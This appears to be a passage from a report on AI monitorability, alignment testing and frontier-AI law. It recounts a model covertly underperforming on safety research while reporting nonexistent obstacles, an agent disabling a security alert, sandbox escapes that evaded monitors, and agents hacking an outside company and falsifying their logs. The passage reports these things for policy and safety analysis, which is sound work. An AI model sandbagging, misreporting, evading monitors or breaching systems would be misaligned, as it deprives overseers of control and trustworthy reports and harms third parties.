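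In most of these tests, Astra was told to evade the monitors, so they measure its ability to do so, not how often it would do so unprompted. But OpenAI later found that when Astra was given safety research, it abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist, though nobody had asked it to. In OpenAI's follow-up experiment, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Astra met about 10% of the hidden grading criteria when a task was described as safety research and about 16% when a matching task was described as capabilities work.

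In most of the original sessions, Astra's reasoning contained no obvious decision to do poor work, and OpenAI's monitors didn't flag it as misaligned. Marcus Williams, an OpenAI researcher, said there was no evidence of a strategy and suggested that Astra found the tasks dubious but didn't want to refuse openly. Telling Astra to be careful made the gap 50% larger, which fits that explanation. If he is right, caution that would be welcome elsewhere was slowing down safety research, and supervisors had to detect the problem from the quality of the work.

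An obedient agent can disable a monitor more directly. HeadTopics' *OpenAI、AIのアライメントを測る3つの手法を解説 AIがテストを見抜く問題も* describes an agent at OpenAI whose user told it not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent thought the instruction covered the monitoring system's notifications too, so it turned off a security alert.

### Why written reasoning became less useful

A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token it produces. It can do some reasoning within that computation, but for longer problems it usually has to write down intermediate steps and read them back. Monitoring works best when a model needs those steps, so a model that can solve more problems without writing them down leaves less for a monitor to read.

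Researchers from several laboratories warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that this source of evidence might not last. More reinforcement learning could move models away from the readable style they learned from human text. Training a model's final answers to look good could also change its reasoning, because largely the same parameters produce both. And if developers use monitors to find and fix faults in training, over many training runs they may end up selecting models whose faults the monitors can't detect.

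The last two possibilities would be interference in the strict sense, because an effort to improve behaviour would weaken monitoring. Early evidence was reassuring. In 2025, Guan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning didn't materially reduce monitorability, and in March 2026 OpenAI still described its models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor.

By November the situation had changed. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, examined two warning signs: how much a model can do without written reasoning, and how well it can control that reasoning. Models can do more without written reasoning as their perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text after pretraining, the initial stage of learning from a huge collection of documents. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average,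 as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

Developers want lower perplexity from pretraining, so this part of the problem comes with ordinary progress. Wang and colleagues found that some changes to a model's architecture, or internal design, also improve unwritten reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase control over the reasoning. Wang and colleagues expect models to become harder to monitor as developers make them more intelligent.

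The role of architecture is disputed. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* reports that Tomek Korbak, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, attributed Astra's lower monitorability to greater intelligence, not to changes in architecture. But Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* reports that OpenAI had recently changed its architecture to let models compute for longer before each token. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two other safety researchers, all of whom had raised concerns about whether people would still be able to follow models' reasoning. OpenAI says it dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information, which they dispute.

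The accounts are easier to reconcile if we separate the two warning signs. In the system card, OpenAI ruled out architecture as the reason Astra had more control over its reasoning than earlier models, whereas Wang and colleagues linked architecture to the other sign, reasoning that a model doesn't write down.

Neither warning sign means that a model has successfully evaded its monitors. The Russian business magazine Инк notes that in some of OpenAI's tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at avoiding monitors. The magazine also points to a commercial cause. A smaller model that reasons at length can sometimes match a larger one that writes little, and is easier to monitor, but uses more computing power. This extra computation resembles the "safety tax" in Dung and Mai's analysis, and a company answering millions of requests has a strong reason to avoid it.

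None of this shows that Astra's alignment training caused the loss. To find out, OpenAI would have to compare Astra with an otherwise identical model that had less of that training. The most obvious way for training to cause the loss would have been to reward or penalise the written reasoning directly, and OpenAI is fairly confident that it didn't do this to any significant extent. For now, the better explanation is that greater capability and more reinforcement learning made Astra harder to monitor, while other parts of the training improved its behaviour.

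Astra is very likely the safer model on ordinary overreach, even though it is harder to monitor. If a monitor missed 10% of Sol's misaligned outcomes in the office tests, about 1.9% of Sol's runs would contain unnoticed misconduct. The share would be lower for Astra as long as the monitor missed less than 55% of Astra's misaligned outcomes. We can infer little from this comparison about deliberate concealment, which is rarer and is where the effectiveness of monitoring fell the most.

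### How much monitoring can still do

AISI found the same trend across several companies' models. In its technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2 December 2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

One of their measures is the hardest mathematics problem that a model can solve without writing any steps, expressed as the time a strong student would need. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports about 40 minutes for Astra and at most 6 minutes for models tested before it. AISI estimated 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 for Sol in the September system card, with a warning that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training.

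AISI also told models to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. A newer model whose maker AISI didn't name did so in 32%. The monitor still caught nearly every escape that required the most complicated actions.

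The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try. If it made an attempt in all the others, it escaped unnoticed in about 0.36 × 0.45 = 16% of runs. Refusal and monitoring back each other up here, and much of the protection came from alignment, even though AISI had asked for the escape and tested a pre-release version without its usual safeguards. With a refusal rate of 90%, the same weak monitor would have missed escapes in 4.5% of runs.

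*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists five conditions that must all hold for monitoring to work, the last being that the monitor catches the harm. If each held 90% of the time, independently, all five would hold only 59% of the time. Improving the monitor helps little if the model has stopped writing down the relevant part of its reasoning.

Monitoring has also had successes since July. In September, a model in training reached the live internet through a configuration error. OpenAI's system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The system uses probes to look for patterns in the model's internal activity, other models to review its reasoning and actions, and investigating agents that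 can read the full record.

Such combinations may partly make up for what written reasoning no longer provides, though AISI says other methods can't yet fully replace it. AISI's earlier report, *Loss of Oversight*, found that many experts were hopeful about training models to be easy to oversee. They disagreed about whether that training would carry over to real use, since a model might just learn to look transparent when it expected a test.

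OpenAI has said that it won't accept a further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model's alignment carries over to new situations. Gizmodo pointed out that OpenAI didn't define the limit. thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the next release, the November version of Astra, did about as well as its predecessor on most alignment tests, but was better at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests and showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested. Monitors that also saw its actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

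### What keeps the risk low at present

Anthropic claimed in a risk report that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. METR assessed that claim in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October 2026. METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

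METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Anthropic had shown METR examples that it left out of the public version, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would therefore have been too optimistic about the monitoring.

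Limited capability protects people regardless of who or what directs the model, but only until the next upgrade. METR's conclusion applied to July, and models have become more capable since then. OpenAI rates Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, which means that with suitable tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Anthropic's Mythos 5.2, which did well in AISI's sandbox test, came out in November.

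### The case for putting alignment first

In the system card, OpenAI calls the model's alignment the main way to prevent harm in large-scale use and says there is no substitute for it. A simple calculation supports the view that alignment becomes more valuable as models improve. Let *a* be the chance that a model attempts something harmful during a task, *c* the chance that it can get past its containment and carry out the attempt, and *m* the chance that no monitor stops it in time. If each chance is conditional on the step before, the probability of harm is *a* × *c* × *m*.

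Suppose better training lowers *a* from 2% to 1%. For a weak model with *c* = 1% and *m* = 10%, this prevents harm in one task in 100,000. For a strong model with *c* = 50% and *m* = 40%, it prevents harm in one task in 500, which is 200 times as often. Alignment and the outer safeguards are substitutes, so improving one prevents more harm when the others are weaker.

But halving *m* for the strong model, from 40% to 20%, would prevent as much harm as halving *a* from 2% to 1%, so the calculation alone doesn't show that alignment should come first. Which to pursue first depends on which improvement is cheaper and which one a developer can confirm it has made.

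Alignment is hard to confirm. If a model behaves well in *n* independent tests, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After a thousand tests without a failure, the rate could still be 0.3%, and ruling out a rate of one in a million would take about 3 million such tests. The tests would also have to resemble real use closely enough that the model behaved the same way in both.

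OpenAI's largest test shows both problems. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and found serious misconduct in 34 of them with Astra and 73 with Sol. It found no cases of the most severe kind, an action that forms part of a broader misaligned plan. By the rule above, the true rate of such actions on these tasks could still be about one in 18,000. OpenAI also relied on a monitor that read the model's reasoning to judge misconduct, so a model that writes less reasoning could receive fewer flags without behaving any better.

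Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found such awareness in 50.6% of its tests at the highest reasoning setting. It concluded that the low rates of misconduct it saw were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment. OpenAI found that Astra kept its advantage over Sol in the coding tasks where neither model mentioned a test, which is reassuring to the extent that written reasoning reliably shows when a model suspects one.

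Training can add to the difficulty. Paul Christiano, who helped invent training from human feedback and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, argues that models sometimes respond to penalties for cheating by cheating more cleverly. According to the introduction to his lectures in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he thinks none of the proposed remedies can be relied on yet. When Astra came out, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made the milder point that progress in intelligence doesn't guarantee progress in alignment (Bensinger, *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*, 2026).

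OpenAI is more cautious in practice than its remark about the main lever might suggest. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says the company can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. During training it depends more on sandboxes and monitoring, and it now trains frontier models without live internet access. Alignment becomes more important once people use a model for real work, because the model then needs access to their files and accounts. This division is reasonable, but developers must determine whether a model is aligned before they loosen the limits that would contain a mistake.

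Outside checks could help. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo and two other assessors to examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. Apollo will test, among other things, whether training encouraged models to work against their developers and whether monitors could detect reasoning about doing so. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, though OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, and argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

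Axios reported on 24 November that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* adds that, according to Axios's sources, some of these models had shown signs of concealing their reasoning or giving misleading explanations that satisfied human monitors.

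OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and it had already held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back too, but that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. The July incident supports Anthropic's point, since most of the agents involved ran on a model that OpenAI never intended to release. The employees' fears come from unnamed sources, and outsiders can't use them to determine how dangerous the models are. But they suggest that some of the people best placed to judge the models' alignment are less confident in it than the published test scores would lead one to expect.

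A monitor prevents less harm when a model rarely misbehaves, so alignment can substitute for monitoring as protection. But better alignment training justifies giving a model more freedom only if developers can see that it worked, and as a source of that evidence, monitoring is closer to a complement. Astra's results show that a developer can improve a model's behaviour while losing some of the ability to check the improvement, though they don't establish that alignment and monitoring interfere with each other.

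## California's frontier AI law before and after the Hugging Face attack

Most of what outsiders know about the July attack and about GPT-6 Astra comes from reports that OpenAI published voluntarily and from investigators it let in. California had already passed a law to make some of this disclosure compulsory. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. But state officials concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report its agents' break-in at Hugging Face.

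SB 53 took the place of a stricter bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits and a kill switch for models. Newsom argued in his veto message, quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. SB 53 also applies only to the largest models, but it mainly requires their developers to provide information.

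### What the law requires and what it leaves to companies

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Most of its duties fall on "large frontier developers", which had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), each of these companies must:

- publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year;
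- publish a report whenever it releases a new frontier model, with a summary of its risk assessments;
- send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, normally every three months;
- report any "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it;
- give safety staff an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company.

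If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

These duties concern "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable risk that a model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

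The framework has to address ten topics, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous, how it protects unreleased models from theft and how it uses outside assessors, but the company chooses what to do about each one. It could presumably write that it rarely uses outside assessors and still comply. Breaking a published commitment is a violation, which gives a cautious company a reason to promise little. The company can also weaken the framework later, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

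Only the Attorney General can sue to enforce these duties, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to face it. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty clause doesn't mention them.

The law also gives officials no routine way to check whether a company follows its framework. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation pointed this out soon after Newsom signed the law, predicting in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, told a hearing in August 2026 that it was unclear whether any company was complying.

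Whistleblowers could fill some of that gap. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing safety staff who report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger arising from catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. But the protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Covered employees must report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone in the company with authority over them or the problem. A report to a journalist or an outside evaluator such as METR doesn't qualify.

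### Was the July attack reportable?

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident as any of four events:

1. someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (its trained parameters), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
2. a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
3. a developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury;
4. a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.

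According to a California Assembly committee analysis, legislators narrowed some of the categories in an earlier draft to incidents that actually cause harm.

The July attack injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so only the fourth event could make it reportable. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examined that event's conditions soon after OpenAI's announcement and concluded that the attack was "arguably" not reportable. They were unsure whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or had just used every available means to finish their task.

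The evidence of deception became stronger in August, when METR reported that agents had tried to fool the grader and falsified some records of their actions. OpenAI could still reply that a grader scores a test and isn't part of its "controls or monitoring", and that the agents had done little to hide their reasoning.

The exception for evaluations probably doesn't help OpenAI. It applies only if the developer designed the evaluation to elicit the deception itself, and OpenAI was using ExploitGym to measure hacking. KQED overstated the exception when it reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

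Arnold and Llerena thought the last condition, a materially higher catastrophic risk, would be the hardest to meet. Almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises the risk a little, and an attack that did limited damage is far less serious than one that kills 50 people. On the other hand, hundreds of agents carried out an unsupervised cyberattack and evaded their developer's control, and the law lists both as ways a catastrophe could happen.

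The state took the narrower view. Mission Local reports that on 10 August an official from the Office of Emergency Services told the legislature that the attack "did not meet the threshold". OpenAI and METR had not yet published their detailed findings, which make the case for reporting look stronger than his answer suggests, though a company could still decline in good faith. Because the company makes the first decision on whether to report, a definition that lawyers can argue either way will produce few reports.

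A report on the attack would have added little. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July and told the public the next day, well within the law's 15-day reporting deadline. The law requires only the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. The report would also have been exempt from public-records requests.

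SB 53 could have required a report before the attack if it had covered any loss of control, with or without an injury. Staff noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May, so a report would have been due around 10 June, a month before the attack. If the duty had begun with the security alert of 27 June, the deadline would have been 12 July, a day after the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. Even a timely report would have helped only if someone had acted on it, and the law gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to stop a test.

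### Models that a company keeps to itself

SB 53 defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, so the law applies to unreleased models, such as the research model behind most of the agents in the attack. Large developers must explain in their frameworks how they manage risks from internal use, including the risk that a model will get around oversight. Developers must report incidents involving internal models on the same terms as other incidents.

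But the public learns much less about them. A company has to publish a model report only when it deploys a model, which the law defines as making it available to a third party. Sharing a model with outsiders mainly for them to develop or evaluate it doesn't count as deployment. So OpenAI had no duty to publish anything about the research model.

The state receives the summaries of internal risk assessments in confidence. Officials may share incident reports with the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but the law has no similar provision for these summaries. Arnold and Llerena think such limits are a mistake, because assessments of unreleased models may be the most useful information states collect for national security.

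They also describe how the duty could backfire. A company that must report on its assessments, with no minimum standard for them, can reduce its exposure by making fewer or weaker ones. SB 53 reduces this danger by requiring the company to follow a framework, though the company writes that framework itself.

The reporting deadline creates a similar problem because it runs from the day a company discovers an incident, so a company that doesn't look for incidents has nothing to report. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched 141,000 of its own test logs and found three cases in which its models had entered real organisations' systems, according to testimony in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). Someone had accidentally connected the test environment to the internet, and the models mistook the real systems for part of the exercise. Anthropic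 might not have searched its logs if Hugging Face had not been attacked.

### OpenAI's request and the September laws

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It wanted the law to require monitoring of frontier models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development, so that models couldn't get around a company's internal controls. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* called this a surprising reversal, because OpenAI had opposed Wiener's 2024 bill.

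The request matched the weaknesses in monitoring and isolation that the attack had exposed at OpenAI. A legal duty would also make competitors pay for protections that OpenAI was now adding. But monitoring alone wouldn't have prevented the failure of 27 June, when staff received an alert but let the run continue.

Newsom signed two bills on 9 September, but neither made those changes. SB 813 creates a class of state-approved assessors called independent verification organisations. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, describes the framework as voluntary and says it takes effect on 1 January. AB 1405, by Bauer-Kahan, regulates people who audit AI systems for compliance with state law and requires them to register with the state from 2029.

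Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that the two laws regulate AI auditors. Neither law requires an AI company to have an audit, although the headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* suggests otherwise. A registered auditor can't assess its own earlier work or take a job in which a financial interest would compromise its objectivity. It also can't assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for the subject of that audit at the client company within the past 12 months. The auditor must report any deficiencies, how to fix them, and whether the client followed its own internal safety standards.

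SB 813 gives companies one new incentive to volunteer for an audit. If someone sues over harm caused by a model, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A company that expects lawsuits may therefore pay for an audit to help show that it took care. How much the audit helps depends on how much weight courts give it, which no court has yet had to decide. If a judge were persuaded by a lenient audit, it would help the company in court without making the public safer.

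On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to bring some of the deadlines forward by about a year. The criteria for approving assessors are now due by May 2027, and the register of auditors should also open that year. He also asked a group of experts to propose further changes to the law, including a kill switch that the government could verify.

Newsom published the resulting recommendations on 18 November. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the state would set minimum safety standards itself and require independent testing throughout training and deployment. Companies would have to report more kinds of incident, and officials could order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency. The state could also limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors.

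These measures would address much of what SB 53 left out, but they aren't law. Wiblin reports in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the legislature returns on 7 December and that the next governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to pursue the measures. SB 53 can't be updated without new legislation. A spokesperson for Newsom told Mission Local that the law was designed to be updated, but its annual review covers only which models and developers it applies to, not the definition of a critical safety incident.

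### The Attorney General's suit

On 16 November, two days before those recommendations, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. He brought two claims under general laws, and neither depends on whether the attack was a critical safety incident.

The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of making misleading statements about its safety and allowing agents to enter other organisations' systems. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes allegations that OpenAI assured the public it tested models under strict controls and constant oversight, while it missed or ignored signs that agents were escaping.

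The second claim is public nuisance, which in California means a harm that affects a community or a considerable number of people. Bonta argues that the danger from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. OpenAI may dispute whether an attack on one company affected enough people. The state seems to answer that the danger is much wider than the attack. Its complaint also describes incidents involving software repositories and government databases, including non-public data from Australian government websites.

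Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. The state hasn't shown that each of these incidents was an attack or harmed anybody. OpenAI's reports do suggest that the July attack was part of a pattern, which matters for the claim in Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) that the attack was "entirely foreseeable".

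In a statement reported in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI said the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It also pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July. Other companies have had similar incidents, including three at Anthropic. This helps OpenAI if the question is whether it behaved worse than its competitors, but it doesn't establish that OpenAI's precautions were adequate, because the whole industry may have taken too little care.

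The fines are small. Bonta is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, OpenAI's two named entities would owe a total of $400,000. The court could count violations differently, for example by the number of misleading statements. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

A court order could have a larger effect. The state wants a judge to make OpenAI monitor its models and test them in secure environments. This would be regulation working through architecture, as Lessig described. It would also give California some of what OpenAI had asked for in legislation. But the order would bind only OpenAI, the case is still at the stage of allegations, and a trial could take years.

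Liability can thus reach conduct that a safety rule missed, as Shavell's model predicts. But Bonta's case relies heavily on information that OpenAI supplied or published. According to the Associated Press, the case also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts, and its research on models that are harder to supervise. Other developers may conclude that disclosing such information makes them easier to sue. A reporting law could counter that by requiring all of them to disclose the same information, so that no company benefits from withholding it.

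At the federal level, the Federal Trade Commission is using a similar general power, its existing authority over unfair or deceptive practices, so it doesn't need a new AI law either. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) that the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

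### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have passed laws modelled partly on SB 53. New York's is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the main elements of all three laws as an inspiration for a possible federal bill. The dates and duties below for New York come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and those for Illinois come partly from the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

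| Law | In force from | Main duties for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Report critical incidents; have annual independent audits from 2028 |

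New York's fines reach $1 million for a first violation, much like California's limit of $1 million for each one.

Arnold and Llerena found that all three laws define a critical safety incident in the same way, so New York's shorter deadline doesn't cover any incident that California's law excludes. With a broader definition, New York's 72-hour deadline would make a real difference. On 5 July OpenAI's responders were dealing with an administrator-level break-in by the company's own agents. If that had counted, a report would have been due by 8 July in New York, three days before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems, but not until 20 July in California, nine days after they entered.

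Illinois has gone further on verification. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) describes the state's SB 315 as the first law in the country to require outside safety auditors. An auditor could answer Bauer-Kahan's question about whether companies follow their own frameworks. But the audits don't begin until 2028, and in 2026 OpenAI went from Sol to the much more capable Astra within a few months.

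### What an auditor can test

In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha and colleagues (2024) argued that four popular proposals for regulating AI (disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing) face the same practical obstacles. Experts haven't agreed on standards and metrics for qualities such as trustworthiness, which auditors would need to measure, and it is often unclear which part of government could apply such standards.

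The recent laws rely on several such measurements. Under SB 53, a company has to assess whether a model could cause a catastrophe and whether its safeguards are adequate. An auditor could confirm that OpenAI had correctly counted Astra's misconduct in a test. But Apollo Research could learn little about Astra's alignment because the model so often suspected it was being tested, and an auditor would have the same problem even if the audit were compulsory.

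The definition of a critical safety incident has the same weakness. Someone has to decide whether a model "deceived" its developer and whether the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena object that a company often can't answer these questions without the investigation that a report is supposed to prompt. They would base the duty to report on facts easier to establish, such as an unexpected security failure or a sign of advanced ability in hacking or biology.

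Auditors can already check whether a sandbox has a route to the internet, whether many agents share one login, whether an agent can alter its own logs and who has authority to stop a run at night. Each of these checks would have revealed a weakness that contributed to the July attack. With existing methods, auditors can therefore verify compliance with legal duties about isolation and incident response more easily than with a duty to show that a model is aligned. They can only partly test a kill switch, because an ordinary drill can show that the switch works but not that a capable model couldn't disable it.

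*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report of 10 November, describes SB 53 as a way of gathering evidence for later policy. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices, and public bodies then verify what the companies report. Although the law took effect nearly a year earlier, the report still treats some basic choices as open, including which companies to cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. It concludes that California needs stronger independent evaluation and must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

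Independent people to do this work may be hard to find. Since working on the report, one contributor has moved to California's Office of Emergency Services, another has moved to Anthropic, and a member of the report's advisory group has joined OpenAI. These moves don't discredit the report, but they suggest that regulators and companies are recruiting from the same small group of experts, which may make AB 1405's limits on auditors' recent employment difficult to satisfy.

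By the first section's test, SB 53's reporting duty and a company's own monitoring are complements. Better monitoring gives the state more information if the law covers what companies find, and a broader law achieves more if companies monitor their systems. Both were weak in July. Audits and methods for testing alignment are complements for a similar reason. The law could also interfere with safety work if the duty to report, or Bonta's use of OpenAI's disclosures, led companies to investigate less. Nobody has yet shown that this is happening, and a minimum standard for monitoring and risk assessments would make it less likely.

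## The European AI Act: turning legal duties into engineering

California's law mainly makes developers disclose how they manage risk. The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring some AI systems to have particular properties, such as letting a person stop them. But it describes those properties in general terms, so somebody has to decide what "effectively overseen" means in software.

The Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, became law in August 2024 and applies in stages. The European Commission's *AI Act* describes four levels of risk. The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring. It allows high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications or scoring exams, but regulates them heavily. Chatbots and deepfakes must meet transparency rules, and most other AI faces few duties or none. General-purpose models, which other companies build into their products, have separate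 rules.

### Who has which duties

Suppose a software company builds a program that uses an OpenAI language model to sort job applications, and sells the program to a supermarket chain. Under the Act, OpenAI is the provider of a general-purpose model, the software company is the provider of a high-risk system, and the supermarket chain is the deployer. A provider is a company that develops a model or system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name.

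OpenAI's duties depend on how much computing power it used to train a model. According to the European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language. Above 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", though the Commission is reviewing that figure. Article 55, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, requires the provider of such a model to test it, including with simulated attacks, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. The provider must also report serious incidents and secure the model against hackers.

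The software company has the most duties. Articles 9 to 15 require it to manage risks, use suitable data, keep documentation and automatic logs, give the supermarket instructions, make human oversight possible (Article 14), and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15). Before selling the program, the company must check it against these requirements in a conformity assessment.

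Under Article 26, the supermarket must follow the instructions and tell its workers about the system. It must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The software company therefore has to build a way to overrule the program, and the supermarket has to employ someone able to use it.

These roles can shift. If the supermarket used a general chatbot to sort applications, Article 25 would make the supermarket the provider of a high-risk system. The chatbot's maker would have to give the supermarket documentation, technical access and information about known weaknesses, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system. A company that ignored such a warning could become responsible for a system it can't properly examine.

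The Act mostly exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market. It therefore probably did not cover the unreleased research model behind most of the July attack, although Article 55 mentions risks from a model's development.

### What applies in December 2026

The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it took effect six days earlier.

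| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on the first eight practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models, including Article 55 |
| 2 August 2026 | Fines for providers of general-purpose models; most transparency rules |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that makes intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material; machine-readable marking by generative systems already on the market in August |
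| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for uses such as hiring, education, credit and law enforcement |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

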